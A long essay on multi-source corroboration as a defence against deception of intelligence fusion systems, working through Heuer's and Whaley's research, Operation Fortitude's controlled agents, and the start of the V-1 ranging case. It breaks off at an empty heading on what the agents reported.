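# Multi-source corroboration as a defense against deception of an intelligence fusion system

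## Channels, corroboration and the claim to be tested

Multi-source corroboration means checking a report from one intelligence source against reports from others before believing it. Armed forces and intelligence services need it partly because their opponents try to mislead them. An army that wants to hide where it will attack can feed false reports to enemy spies, put up dummy tanks for enemy aircraft to photograph, or broadcast radio traffic for units that do not exist. Each trick targets one method of collecting intelligence. The traditional defence is to use several methods, keep them separate, and check whether their results agree.

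Cases from 1943 to the present offer evidence of how well corroboration works as a defence, but its reliability now also depends on software. When people in separate offices read the agents' reports, photographs and intercepted messages, they usually made different mistakes. If a single AI system reads all of this material and errs slightly in one direction, its results may agree because of that error.

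### How reports reach an assessment

A collection channel is a means by which an intelligence service gathers information. Some channels are human, such as an agent inside a ministry, a deserter, or a refugee who passed a convoy on the road. Others are technical, such as radio interception or overhead imagery (pictures from aircraft, drones or satellites). In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, the text of a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, R. V. Jones compared the arrangement to a human head, which takes in sight, sound, smell and touch separately and leaves the brain to interpret them. Jones, a physicist, had done similar interpretive work while building up Britain's scientific intelligence during the Second World War.

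A raw signal goes through several steps before it becomes a report. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, radio operators took down enciphered German messages as sequences of letters. Cryptographers deciphered them, and other experts corrected errors of transmission and reception. A unit called Hut 3 then edited the texts and compared them with any parallel information before they went to people like Jones, who advised the Air Staff. A stream is this whole chain, meaning the reports from one channel and the people or machines that process them before they are brought together with other reports.

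Intelligence is collected by source, but customers want answers by subject. An admiral who asks about a harbour doesn't much care which parts of the answer came from intercepts. The fusion system is the people or software that combine the streams to produce that answer.

Two reports are independent when no common cause of error links them, so that a fault in one does not make the other wrong. A shared fault is a single cause, such as one controller, one informant or one processing system, that makes several reports wrong together. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American judgement that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants rested very largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose roughly one hundred reports were all only as good as he was. Shared faults can also creep in quietly. Hut 3 compared decrypts with other information before sending them on, so a later reader who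 found that a decrypt agreed with a photograph could have been looking at a text whose editors already had the photograph in mind. Jones warned of something similar in the briefing of sources. A source who hears too much of what his handlers already know may, without meaning to, colour his next reports to match. (He added that some of his own best sources worked better the more he told them, so a flat rule against briefing would have cost him.)

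### What a deceiver needs

James Bruce, who worked on the subject inside American intelligence, separates denial from deception in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020). Denial is anything that eliminates, impairs or neutralises collection in any channel, human or technical, such as camouflage nets or good encryption. Deception manipulates collection, analysis or public opinion by putting information into the channels to influence what analysts and their customers conclude. That information may be false or misleading, but it may also be true information that the deceiver has tailored, which a service will miss if it only checks whether each report is accurate.

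One classification in the US National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, splits every deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. In practice the two go together. A dummy airfield, for example, does little for an air force if the enemy can also see the real one.

The deceiver therefore needs to control what the target sees and to get feedback on what the target has come to believe. The National Research Council describes a "deception circle", an idea attributed to James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA. An outside person, typically an enemy agent posing as an informant, supplies the false picture. An inside person, such as a mole in the target's own service, reports how the target is responding, and the deceiver adjusts the next instalment accordingly. A controlled source, one whose reports the deceiver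 writes or stages, can fill the outside role. In Operation Fortitude in 1944, double agents under British control reported a fictitious army to German intelligence.

A deceiver needs less feedback when the lie reinforces what the target already expects than when it must change the target's mind. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Richards Heuer (1981) drew on experimental psychology to argue that a reinforcing deception leaves a large margin for error. The target will miss some of the planted clues and misread others, with little effect on the outcome. If the deceiver has to change the target's mind, the same misreadings can ruin the plan.

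### Why several channels should help

Jones saw intelligence and deception as a contest in which one side tries to open as many channels as possible, while the other tries to block some of them and send false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many as it can. He advised using more channels and making each one more sophisticated, so that a fake signal would not match a genuine one.

The case for multiplying channels rests on an asymmetry that he leaves mostly implicit. Real events leave consistent traces without anyone coordinating them. When a division moves into a wood, its lorries churn up the track, its radios transmit and the villagers see it. A deceiver who wants an empty wood to look full must manufacture every trace, on matching dates and at a matching scale. Suppose, for illustration, that he has a one-in-five chance of slipping in any given channel and that the slips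 are unrelated. Across five channels, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This result depends heavily on the slips being unrelated. If three of the five channels run through one controlled network and either all slip or all hold, the deceiver in effect faces three channels, and the chance drops to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

That gives a claim which history could refute. Separate streams expose a deception when:

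1. at least one channel lies outside the deceiver's control;
2. that channel carries evidence on the point at issue;
3. someone compares it with the other channels and acts on a mismatch.

A satellite that the deceiver cannot influence may still be useless for learning what a general intends to do next month. Corroboration is support from a report that could have contradicted the first one. A picture of a car park cannot contradict an agent's account of a cabinet meeting, so it cannot corroborate it either. If two channels contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch alone does not establish which.

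A useful mismatch can also come from within a single channel. From the late 1940s the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, and disguised them as research facilities to mislead overhead collection. According to Bruce, an American Air Force group exposed their purpose in the early 1980s by looking for anomalies and changes across ten years of imagery. This is closer to Jones's advice about deepening a single channel. The builders could make the sites look innocent in any one photograph but not throughout a decade of them. The group mainly contributed the comparison, since the coverage went back years.

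Agreement between channels can also be a reason for worry. In the early 1980s, staff at the US National Security Council noticed that themes in Soviet propaganda aimed at Western academics and journalists were also appearing in secret American intelligence reports. Both portrayed a more benign Soviet Union. The two channels would agree if this picture were true, but also if the same source had supplied both. Bruce presents the common source as a suspicion, held by officials who already thought American intelligence was underperforming. Still, they were asking whether the reports had a common source, which cannot be determined by counting the reports that agree.

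### Heuer's objection

Heuer agrees that a deceiver should control as many channels as possible because, he argues, people place more confidence in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body with some contradictions. He disagrees about the contradictory evidence that gets through, which he expects to have very little effect.

Heuer argues partly from experiments on judgement, which show that additional information generally does not make an analyst's judgement more accurate but does make the analyst much more sure of it. The analyst interprets the new material in light of existing beliefs and takes it as confirmation. The United States had responded to the threat of deception for many years by improving collection, but Heuer thought the new technical systems had improved answers to specific, limited questions while contributing little to estimates of intentions or strategy.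 He makes an exception for highly diagnostic information, meaning information that discriminates between rival explanations, which is the kind of evidence that the claim about separate streams requires. But he doubts that extra collection would supply enough of it to reduce vulnerability much, and he puts analysis ahead of collection.

The other part concerns how people handle evidence that doesn't fit. Impressions form quickly and then resist change, and intelligence arrives in small pieces, none of which is enough on its own to overturn a view. Heuer cites the American postmortem on the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, in which analysts described hastily comparing each day's report with the previous day's and never reviewing the accumulated evidence as a whole. People also handle reliability crudely, either treating a source that is right 80% of the time as always right or discarding its reports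 altogether.

Impressions persist even after the evidence for them is discredited. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. After the researchers revealed this, the participants still believed that they were good or bad at the task. By analogy, a service that learns its agent is under enemy control may keep the beliefs the agent planted, and may also doubt the news about the agent. In Heuer's most extreme example, the British, who were running captured German spies as double agents during the war, tried to make one of them look like a traitor to Germany so that the others would seem more trustworthy by contrast. However blatant his behaviour, the Germans refused to believe that he was disloyal.

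Warning the target to look out for deception may make matters worse. An alerted analyst becomes more sceptical of all the evidence and so relies more on preconceptions. If the deceiver is playing to those preconceptions, the item the analyst discards as a plant will almost certainly be the true one. A fusion system could likewise have an honest channel, detect that it conflicts with the others, and resolve the conflict by dismissing it.

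The objection therefore challenges the third condition but not the first two. It rests mostly on laboratory work, and Heuer acknowledges that generalising from the laboratory is risky. He discussed the findings with experienced intelligence analysts in training courses and informally repeated several experiments with them, which is some reassurance, but not much.

### Whaley's cases

For historical support, Heuer turned to Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a study of surprise and deception in war from 1914 to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. By Heuer's account, Whaley analysed 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was attempted, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The attacker never had perfect security, and more or less specific warnings were present in every case.

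This last finding weakens the case for relying on more channels. The calculation about slips gives the chance that some contradictory sign reaches the target, and in Whaley's cases that chance looks close to one, yet most of the deceptions worked. Collection may still have mattered, since "more or less specific" covers a wide range and a vague rumour of attack is much weaker than decisive evidence. But the finding does suggest that the usual failure comes after collection.

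Whaley also found ten occasions on which detailed military plans fell into enemy hands before an attack. Five plans were fabrications and five were genuine. The enemy misjudged nine of the ten, accepting all five fabrications and rejecting four of the genuine plans as fakes.

Ten cases are very few, and the pattern could partly reflect which episodes historians wrote up, but it does show that suspicion can also do harm. Heuer cites November 1977, when Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. He points out that once an analyst assumes deception, almost any evidence will fit. The case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to the United States, shows how long such suspicion can last. Bruce describes a decade of suspicion that Nosenko was part of a Soviet master plot, and attributes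 the excesses of Angleton's counterintelligence staff to an exaggerated view of how pervasive Soviet deception was.

### What such figures leave out

The 91% needs careful interpretation because of how the cases entered the sample. Whaley explained that only six had come to his attention already labelled as deception. About halfway through the research, he adopted a rule of looking closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise and, if he found even faint hints of it, searching for verification among independent sources or channels.

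A search that starts from surprise will tend to miss deceptions that failed early, because a target that saw through the trick wasn't surprised. This raises the measured success rate. Deceptions that nobody has discovered are also missing, and because these succeeded by definition, their absence lowers the rate. Nobody knows how large either group is. The first gap is more damaging for the question of separate streams, because if a photograph corrected an agent's false report and the staff moved on, the episode would look like ordinary competent work, and probably no historian would classify it as deception.

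Heuer notes that successful deceptions are memorable, that nobody writes books about operations in which no one attempted deception, and that imagined deceptions are studied less than real ones. *Midway Revisited*, a later paper from the research organisation MITRE, similarly observes that there are many accounts of military deception but few of counter-deception.

The cases that later sections can examine are those that left a record, so they can show how corroboration worked or broke down but not how often. Whaley's method does count in favour of corroboration, though, because he uncovered these deceptions by looking for agreement among independent sources, without needing his top-secret clearance and shortly before the British and American governments began to open their wartime files. But unlike a wartime staff, he had time and no earlier estimate to defend.

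### Heuer's remedies

Heuer did not think any programme could eliminate vulnerability to deception, and he offered his proposals as suggestions. He was unconvinced by simply giving more weight to tactical indicators, the specific reports of preparations for an attack. A study of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, had found that such indicators were present and discounted each time. But the study had left out cases where staffs rightly dismissed alarming reports, and giving all such reports more weight would mean more false alarms.

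He preferred to change how analysts reason. He wanted them to write out a full set of hypotheses, including deception, and list what they would expect to observe under each. They should also ask what would be visible if the enemy were planning a given action, and whether anyone has seen it. He wanted them to judge each piece of evidence by how well it distinguishes between the hypotheses, because evidence that seems to support a favoured view is often just as compatible with its rivals.

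Let N be the hypothesis that the enemy will attack in the north, and S that he will attack in the south and is faking preparations in the north. A piece of evidence E multiplies the odds of N against S by P(E | N) / P(E | S). Suppose an agent reports tanks in the north, and suppose that if the north is a fake, the agent is part of it. He would send the report with perhaps 90% probability under either hypothesis. The ratio is 1, so the report changes nothing, however vivid it is. Now suppose that radio interceptors hear no supply traffic in the north. If a real attack were coming, they might miss the traffic 10% of the time. If the preparations were fake and the deceiver had not simulated supply units, they would hear nothing perhaps 80% of the time. The ratio is 1/8, so even odds become eight to one in favour of a fake. The numbers are invented, but they show why a channel outside the deceiver's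 control can be worth more than several inside it. However, analysts can only count the silence as evidence of a fake if someone has already thought of S.

Heuer proposed a counterdeception staff for questions too large for one person. Counterintelligence officers already checked human sources on the collection side, but the analytical side had no equivalent. His example was the dispute over whether the Soviet Union was misleading the United States about its strategic missiles during arms control talks. One analyst could hardly be expected to build the best possible case both for and against deception, so the organisation should assign a staff to represent the deception hypothesis. He wanted this staff to become neither an analytical elite nor an official devil's advocate, and he acknowledged that this would be difficult.

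In 1983 President Reagan ordered the creation of an organised national capability for analysing deception, and the next year the intelligence agencies set up a joint Denial and Deception Analysis Committee. Bruce credits the change to pressure from the White House and Congress and to the enthusiasm of William Casey, the director of central intelligence. Some CIA managers resisted, partly to protect their resources and partly because the memory of Angleton had made many in the operations directorate hostile to any talk of strategic deception. The capability declined steeply after Casey left in 1987, recovered under James Woolsey between 1993 and 1995, and then lapsed again.

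## Operation Fortitude, 1944: a fictitious army reported by controlled agents

By the spring of 1944, German commanders expected British and American forces to invade occupied Europe from England, but they did not know where. The Allies had chosen Normandy, and Operation Fortitude was their plan to make the Germans guard other coasts. The operation challenges the claim about separate streams because German intelligence received matching reports from several sources, and their agreement made it more confident in a false picture.

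Fortitude North threatened Norway. Fortitude South, which mattered more, threatened the Pas de Calais, the part of the French coast nearest England. Nobody could hide the Normandy landing once troops were ashore, so the planners wanted a deception that would remain believable afterward. Before the landing, they wanted the Germans to expect the main assault at the Pas de Calais about 45 days after the real date. After it, they wanted the Germans to see Normandy as a diversion meant to draw their reserves away before the main assault.

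Michael Handel (1987), in *Strategic and Operational Deception in the Second World War*, calls this a double bluff. He finds an earlier example in Palestine in 1917, when the British led the Turks to mistake the real attack on Beersheba for a feint covering an attack on Gaza. A double bluff can keep working after the fighting starts, because a commander who thinks he is facing a feint holds back his reserves. General Montgomery's chief of staff, Francis de Guingand, pushed for more emphasis on this later phase.

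To make the threat of a second landing believable, the Allies invented much of an army group, the First US Army Group, supposedly based in Kent and Essex, well away from the real invasion force gathering further west. *Agent GARBO*, MI5's own account, puts the invented strength at 11 divisions, or 150,000 men. Controlled agents reported these divisions alongside real formations and named a real general, George Patton, as commander of the whole group. The Germans thought him the boldest of the Allied generals.

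### The double-cross system

The Germans relied heavily on their spies in Britain, and the British controlled those spies. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who helped to manage them, wrote a secret report on the system in 1945. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) claimed that "we actively ran and controlled" the German espionage system in Britain.

The network of controlled agents began with Arthur Owens, code-named SNOW, who offered himself to MI5 before the war. The Germans gave him a transmitter and told new spies to contact agents already in place, who were working for MI5. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), a US Air Force staff-college paper, reports that of the 21 spies Germany sent ahead of its planned invasion of England, 20 surrendered or were captured and the last killed himself. The spies shared a fault in recruitment, because one bad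 contact had compromised everyone who came after him.

MI5's section B1A ran the agents. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX, or double cross, decided which true information the agents could pass on. They needed some because an agent whose reports were all wrong would not have lasted. In November 1942 one agent wrote that a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. It was bound for the landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but the British had timed it to arrive too late to be useful, and the Germans replied that the reports were magnificent.

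GARBO, whose real name was Juan Pujol, wrote that letter. He was a Spaniard who loathed Nazism. British officials in Spain and Portugal turned him away three times in 1941, so he persuaded the Germans to hire him and wrote to them from Lisbon, using a guidebook to England and pretending to be in London. When he told them that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, they seem not to have noticed the error. After he reached London in April 1942, he and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. By MI5's count, the pair wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. Between January 1944 and the landings, GARBO and his controllers in Madrid also exchanged more than 500 radio messages.

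The Germans saw the fictitious sub-agents as 27 extra vantage points. If a report turned out to be false, GARBO could blame the sub-agent and drop him, or MI5 could invent a fatal illness for him.

BRUTUS was Roman Garby-Czerniawski, a Polish air force officer. The Germans had captured and recruited him, but he went to MI5 when he reached England in 1942. He relied less on fictitious sub-agents. His work as a Polish liaison officer gave him a reason to visit Polish troops in Scotland, and he later told the Germans he had a post at the headquarters of Patton's army group, where he could report on its movements at first hand.

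The British got feedback from codebreakers rather than from the mole in Berlin that Angleton's "deception circle" would have required. Madrid radioed GARBO's reports to Berlin in cipher, German officers discussed them in cipher, and the British read much of both. Norman Holmes Pearson, an American who worked on wartime counterespionage, wrote in the foreword to Masterman's report that this was the test of any plan of deception. German questionnaires also helped, because the ports a spymaster asked about and those he ignored revealed what he thought he already knew.

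Tavares describes the arrangement as a closed loop and gives an example from Fortitude North. Decrypts indicated that the Germans already believed a full British army was in Scotland, with an American corps attached. GARBO's sub-agents then reported the headquarters of a British Fourth Army in Edinburgh, and BRUTUS described its invented corps in detail, including the soldiers' sleeve badges. When the Germans doubted something, the agents could later disown it.

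### How one office wrote many reports

After the war, Colonel Roger Hesketh, who had run the planting of reports at Eisenhower's headquarters, wrote a secret history of Fortitude. T. L. Cubbage describes it in a chapter of Handel's collection. In the three months before the landing, Hesketh's section consisted of three officers and a secretary.

The section worked from a plan that listed, by date, the movement of every formation in the story, real or invented, so an agent had to be in the right county on the right day. Working out how the agent could have learned a lie was often harder than deciding what lie to tell. For each item the staff picked a suitable agent, and his MI5 case officer came over to agree the sense of the message. The case officer and the agent then put it into the agent's usual style, and a radio operator sent it. Montgomery's headquarters had to approve every troop movement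 the section wanted to report, so Hesketh's brother Cuthbert carried papers there almost daily.

Most of the messages reported small details. MI5's case officers had found that German officers valued a sighting of a particular division near a particular town much more than a minister's overheard remark about strategy. A sighting left the German analyst to draw the conclusion himself, which probably made him more attached to it.

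In late April 1944, GARBO reported that the American 6th Armored and 28th Divisions had moved to the Dover area, but they were at Swansea and in Wiltshire. A few days later BRUTUS reported the same move. The Germans had recruited the two men separately, so an officer comparing their reports had good reason to think that one confirmed the other. But BRUTUS's report did not corroborate GARBO's, because the two could not have disagreed unless somebody in Hesketh's office had made a mistake.

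### Radio, dummies, photographs and diplomats

The Allies expected the Germans to check the agents against other channels, and they prepared something for each.

The Allies simulated the radio traffic of Patton's army group from 24 April, with a small team imitating the signals of a force of 150,000 men. When real units moved to their embarkation ports they went silent, and operators left behind kept up their usual chatter. British officers took care over the simulation because they thought German interceptors could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours. It is less clear how much the Germans learned from the traffic. Tavares thinks that they used intercepts extensively to fill gaps in the agents' reports. He also notes that the German army's listening units in Norway had moved to Finland to work against the Russians, so part of the traffic for Fortitude North went unheard.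 Hesketh wrote that some methods of deception succeeded and others failed, and Cubbage calls the double agents the most effective.

To deceive German aerial reconnaissance, the planners placed dummy landing craft, lit at night, in the estuaries of south-east England and dummy radio masts near Dover. Few aircraft came. British fighters made reconnaissance so dangerous that, according to a postwar German account, the Luftwaffe often obtained results only by accident. In Scotland the planners decided they did not need elaborate visual tricks. The Germans therefore received little information, true or false, from aerial imagery. Reports of landing craft on the rivers Deben and Orwell did reach informants of Hitler's intelligence staff when GARBO mentioned the craft in June.

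The deception plan included air raids on the Pas de Calais, which the Germans could observe directly. GARBO later cited those raids as a reason to expect a landing there. A German officer might have taken the bombing as evidence from outside the agent network, although the people directing the deception influenced both the raids and the agents' reports.

In March 1944 the Allies also mounted Operation Graffham, a set of diplomatic approaches meant to suggest that Sweden might side with them during an attack on Norway. It made little impression. Klaus-Jürgen Müller, a German military historian writing in Handel's collection, found that on 19 April the army's western intelligence branch, Foreign Armies West, told its superiors that operations against Denmark or Sweden were highly unlikely. In late May the Allies sent an actor who resembled Montgomery to Gibraltar, hoping that Spanish observers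 would see him and tell the Germans that the invasion was not close. Tavares counts the trip among the successes but cites no German record of it.

German files suggest that Fortitude North had less effect than the men who ran it believed. Tavares credits it with helping to hold down a garrison of about 250,000 men in Norway, of whom General Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations in the German high command, later called 150,000 "insurance" against a landing. Müller's figures suggest that these troops were already there before the deception. Hitler had feared a landing in Norway since a British raid on the Lofoten islands in March 1941. The Germans had 13 divisions there in both October 1943 and May 1944, mostly units of low fighting value, and they moved their only tank force out of Norway that May.

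### What Hesketh found in the German files

Hesketh could study both sides of the exchange, which few students of deception have been able to do. He knew what his section had sent, and after the war he searched for those messages in captured copies of two regular German intelligence summaries, one on the western front and one on Britain.

Hesketh traced 208 passages to agents under MI5's control. BRUTUS accounted for 91 and GARBO for 86, together 85% of the total. TATE accounted for only 11, and Hesketh admitted that he did not understand why TATE had done so badly. Others, such as BRONX and TREASURE, got almost no response. In Lisbon in March 1944, however, TRICYCLE delivered a false order of battle that Foreign Armies West accepted as genuine.

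These figures show that the Germans repeatedly added invented reports to their order of battle, and that two men supplied most of them. They don't show what fraction of the summaries came from controlled agents, because Hesketh counted only the passages he could trace to them. He was also assessing his own work. He seems to have been uneasy about that, since he opened the history with Aesop's fly, which sits on the axle of a chariot and admires the dust it thinks it is raising. Still, other people can check a match between a message and a passage in a captured file, which makes it better evidence than a deceiver's recollection of success.

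The Germans also overestimated the total number of divisions in Britain. Tavares reports that they estimated 55 in January 1944, when there were 37, and 79 in May, when there were 52, so both estimates were too high by about half. Elsewhere he gives an estimate of 90 against an actual 44, but this comparison is less reliable because the 44 are the divisions available for the invasion and the 90 comes from David Irving, a discredited writer on Nazi Germany.

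Fortitude cannot account for all of that overcount. Eisenhower issued the Fortitude directive on 26 February, after the January estimate. The excess in May was 27 divisions, of which Patton's army group accounts for 11. The fictitious forces in Scotland and Iceland cover some of the rest, and the Germans may have added errors of their own. Earlier British deception may explain at least part of the inflation that preceded Fortitude, since Foreign Armies West had already put 11 imaginary divisions in southern England by late 1943, a year in which the Allies were running other deceptions about a cross-Channel attack.

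The size of the error made a second landing plausible. About eight divisions landed on 6 June, so if the Allies had 79, most of their army had not yet landed.

### GARBO's message of 9 June

GARBO sent his most important messages in the days around the landing. To earn German trust, he first had to send them something true. With Eisenhower's permission, he told Madrid to listen at three in the morning on 6 June for urgent news, which was that troops in Southampton were about to sail. The warning would come too late for the Germans to move divisions in response. Madrid's operator missed the transmission, GARBO sent a furious complaint about negligence, and his reputation improved. On 8 June he began to name Allied units fighting in Normandy, most of which the Germans had already identified.

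By half past ten that evening, the German high command had agreed to release some of its reserves and had ordered the 1st SS Panzer Division, part of the 116th Panzer Division and other troops to Army Group B, which was fighting the invasion. The 1st SS Panzer Division began to leave its area near Bruges.

GARBO transmitted from 12:07 to 2:09 a.m. on 9 June. He said that three of his sub-agents had come to London to report, and he listed the main formations, real and invented, still in Sussex, Kent and East Anglia. One informant had told him that there were 75 divisions in the country before the assault. He reasoned that if the Allies used 20 or 25 in Normandy, they would have some 50 left for a second attack, and that the Normandy landing was a trap to make Germany move its reserves hastily. He asked Madrid to send the report urgently to the high command.

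Madrid forwarded GARBO's message to Berlin, where officials shortened it to a summary that reached Hitler's headquarters in the Bavarian Alps at 22:20 on 9 June, some twenty hours after GARBO had signed off. Berlin had added that nearly all his reports from the past week had proved right. Colonel Krummacher, the liaison officer for intelligence, underlined the words about a diversion and wrote that they confirmed a view "already held by us". Jodl initialled the sheet, and a pencil mark shows that Hitler saw it. At 07:30 the next morning Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, halted the 1st SS Panzer Division, citing "certain information". Cubbage, drawing on Hesketh, says that the counter-order affected the movements of at least four divisions and perhaps six.

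GARBO's report was one of three on 9 June that pointed to another landing. Earlier that day the Germans had intercepted a coded phrase sent from London to a resistance network in Brussels that they had secretly taken over. They read it as news that an invasion fleet had sailed. The local German station thought that London must know about the takeover and was probably lying. A higher headquarters disagreed, and Krummacher did not show the message to Jodl. That evening a report from an agent in Stockholm called JOSEPHINE predicted a second main attack on the Pas de Calais. This report also went to Jodl and Hitler.

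MI5 did not control JOSEPHINE, and Tavares treats her report as independent corroboration of GARBO. Hesketh found that she was probably an invention of Dr Kraemer, a German in Stockholm who had access to documents of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. He read the Fortitude story in reports that his own service had received from British-controlled agents, embellished it and sold it back. The two reports of a second landing reached the Germans through different cities but originated in the same London office.

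Hesketh concluded that GARBO's message tipped the balance, but part of the evidence is weak. When Cuthbert Hesketh first asked Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the high command, in 1946 what the "certain information" had been, Keitel could not recall the incident and suggested air reconnaissance of shipping, or a report from the navy or air force. Only after Cuthbert showed him GARBO's message did he say it was 99% certain that this was the information. Later both generals saw all three messages. Keitel stood by GARBO, while Jodl slightly preferred JOSEPHINE. The order of arrival favours GARBO, and so does a surviving heading in the high command's war diary for 10 June, "News from Madrid". The larger claim, that a report descended from Fortitude stopped the tanks, does not depend on which of the two it was.

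### The channels outside British control

The Germans had other sources, but none of them met all three of the conditions set out earlier.

Aerial reconnaissance came closest to an independent check on the agents' reports. Clear photographs of Kent taken over several weeks might have shown camps too few or too empty for the troops that the agents described. The dummy craft would have made the photographs harder to interpret, and a single chance picture of them could even have supported the deception. Repeated coverage would have been harder to fake, as American analysts of the Soviet command posts later found, but the Luftwaffe could not get it.

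The agents London did not control were worthless for a different reason. OSTRO, in Lisbon, was the creation of a businessman named Paul Fidrmuc, who made his reports up. British officials were so worried he might guess the truth that they discussed getting rid of him. On 31 May he forecast the invasion correctly, apparently from imagination alone. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, remembered Hitler saying on 6 June that one report had given the exact place, day and hour, and that this proved Normandy was not the real invasion. Hitler's conclusion was foolish, but the report deserved no trust either.

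The Germans identified Allied units in the Normandy fighting, which gave them genuine evidence of which divisions had landed. GARBO had taken care to report those divisions correctly. When the identifications matched his list, the Germans became more confident in his account of Kent, which the identifications couldn't test.

Examining GARBO's own transmissions more closely might have helped the Germans detect the deception. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, an online essay on wartime radio security, collects historians' comments on his two-hour transmission. British agents in occupied Europe had orders to transmit for less than five minutes to avoid detection, and several of the historians think the length alone should have given him away. David Kahn believes instead that the risk GARBO took convinced the Germans that the message was important. The long transmission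 was also less suspicious than it looks, because by 1943 the British had relaxed their detection of illicit transmitters at home. Even so, someone who knew about radio direction-finding could have asked how GARBO avoided capture, without having any view about whether the Allies would land at Calais.

In a sense, Germany kept its intelligence streams separate. The Abwehr ran agents, the air force took photographs, the army intercepted radio, and Foreign Armies West assembled order-of-battle estimates. The SS had its own intelligence service, which was absorbing the Abwehr in the months before the invasion, after Hitler dismissed the Abwehr's chief in February. These bodies were rivals, and Tavares notes that they had no central clearing house, so their reports often duplicated or contradicted each other. Michael Howard, the official British historian of the deception, thought that Abwehr officers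 in comfortable neutral capitals felt they were doing their job as long as they sent in some kind of information, which gave them little reason to expose a productive spy.

Separating German analysts further by source would not have helped much. An office that read only the agents' reports and another that read only the radio intercepts would both have found Patton's army, because the Allies had planted it in both. The Germans lacked someone who tracked where each report came from. Such a person could have found in Germany's own files that JOSEPHINE's reports resembled earlier Abwehr reports. By the time a summary reached Hitler, it included Berlin's praise for the source but almost nothing about how the source had obtained the information.

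### How much did Fortitude add to what the Germans already believed?

Accounts agree that the Germans kept strong forces near Calais after 6 June. MI5 says that two armoured and 19 infantry divisions stayed there through July and August, and that Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to use his divisions in Normandy. Tavares counts seven offensive divisions held back, but notes that four armoured or motorised ones did reach Normandy. Eisenhower told his superiors that he could not exaggerate the value of the threat to the Pas de Calais.

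The disagreement is about the cause. MI5 itself says Hitler had always thought the Pas de Calais the most likely target, and Krummacher's note on GARBO's message records that it agreed with an opinion he already held. Like the large majority of Whaley's cases, Fortitude exploited a preconception. Handel gives a comparable example from 1917, when the British were persuading the Turks that Gaza was the target, which the Turks already believed. The British also tried to suggest a landing in northern Syria from Cyprus, but the Turks had not been expecting one, sent an aircraft to look, and dismissed the idea. A sceptic could say that the agents told the Germans what they would have thought anyway. David Kenyon, a historian of Bletchley Park, adds that even if the Abwehr believed a report, the high command did not necessarily believe it, and it did not necessarily change German policy.

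Müller states the objection about method best, though he applies it to other operations. In 1943 the Allies tried to draw German forces away from Sicily by hinting at landings in Sardinia and Greece, partly through false papers planted on a corpse that washed ashore in Spain. German divisions did go to the Balkans, and British writers credited the deception. Müller found other reasons in the German records, above all Hitler's fear that Italy was about to collapse. He wants historians to reconstruct how a decision was made before they name its cause. By that standard, the presence of German divisions at Calais is weak evidence that Fortitude kept them there. But Müller accepts that fictitious invasion forces in southern England deceived the Germans in 1943, and that this was part of the reason they moved a tank division from Norway to the Pas de Calais.

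The orders of 8 to 10 June are the best evidence against the sceptics' view that preconception alone held back the reserves. Preconception alone would not explain why the high command was releasing them on the night of 8 June. That decision was reversed within a day and a half, and the two agent reports that Hitler saw in between both came from Fortitude. Keitel's shaky memory weakens this account but gives little support to a rival one.

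To expect a landing at Calais, the Germans also had to believe that the Allies had an army for it. Hesketh thought that no message could have moved the Germans on 10 June unless they had already accepted that Patton's army group existed, and that GARBO and BRUTUS had together convinced them of it. This seems right, although German estimates of Allied strength were too high before Fortitude began. Hitler's expectation of a landing at Calais probably explains why the Germans watched it before the Normandy landing. It explains less well why they were still watching in July, when a large Allied army was ashore in Normandy. By then the invented divisions were probably the more important reason. How long they would have waited without GARBO is unknown, because the German files record what the high command decided but only occasionally why.

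## The V-1 bombardment of London, 1944: agents believed over radio bearings

A week after the Normandy landing, Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft with explosive warheads, at London from ramps in northern France. The launch crews could not see where the bombs fell, so they depended on some of the same British-controlled agents who were reporting Patton's fictitious army. If one much-repeated account is right, they also had radio bearings, which the British did not control and which gave true evidence of where the bombs were falling, but they believed the agents instead.

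### How the crews set the range

An autopilot kept the V-1 on course, and a small propeller on its nose drove a counter. Before launch, the crew set the counter to the number of turns that should bring the bomb over its target. When the count ran out, the controls tipped the bomb into a dive. To shorten the range of later bombs, the crew set a smaller number.

The propeller measured distance through the air, so a headwind made the bomb fall short. The regiment that fired the V-1s, under Colonel Max Wachtel, also had little practice. According to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history, two-thirds of the regiment's sites had fired no trial shots when the offensive opened on 12 June. Ten bombs left the ramps that night and four reached England. In a second attempt, from 15 to 16 June, the regiment fired 244 bombs at London. Of the 73 that reached Greater London by midnight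 on the 16th, more than two-thirds fell south of the Thames. Masterman says most V-1s were landing two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square.

Wachtel could correct this error only if someone told him about it. On the first night of heavy firing, the crew of a German aircraft saw a bright glow over the target, but he could not work out distances from a glow. German intelligence therefore asked every active agent in Britain many questions about the bombs. At the end of June it also parachuted in its agent ZIGZAG, with two radio sets, £6,000 and orders that included reporting flying-bomb damage. ZIGZAG had already worked for the British after an earlier drop, and he now sent his damage reports under their control.

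### What the agents reported

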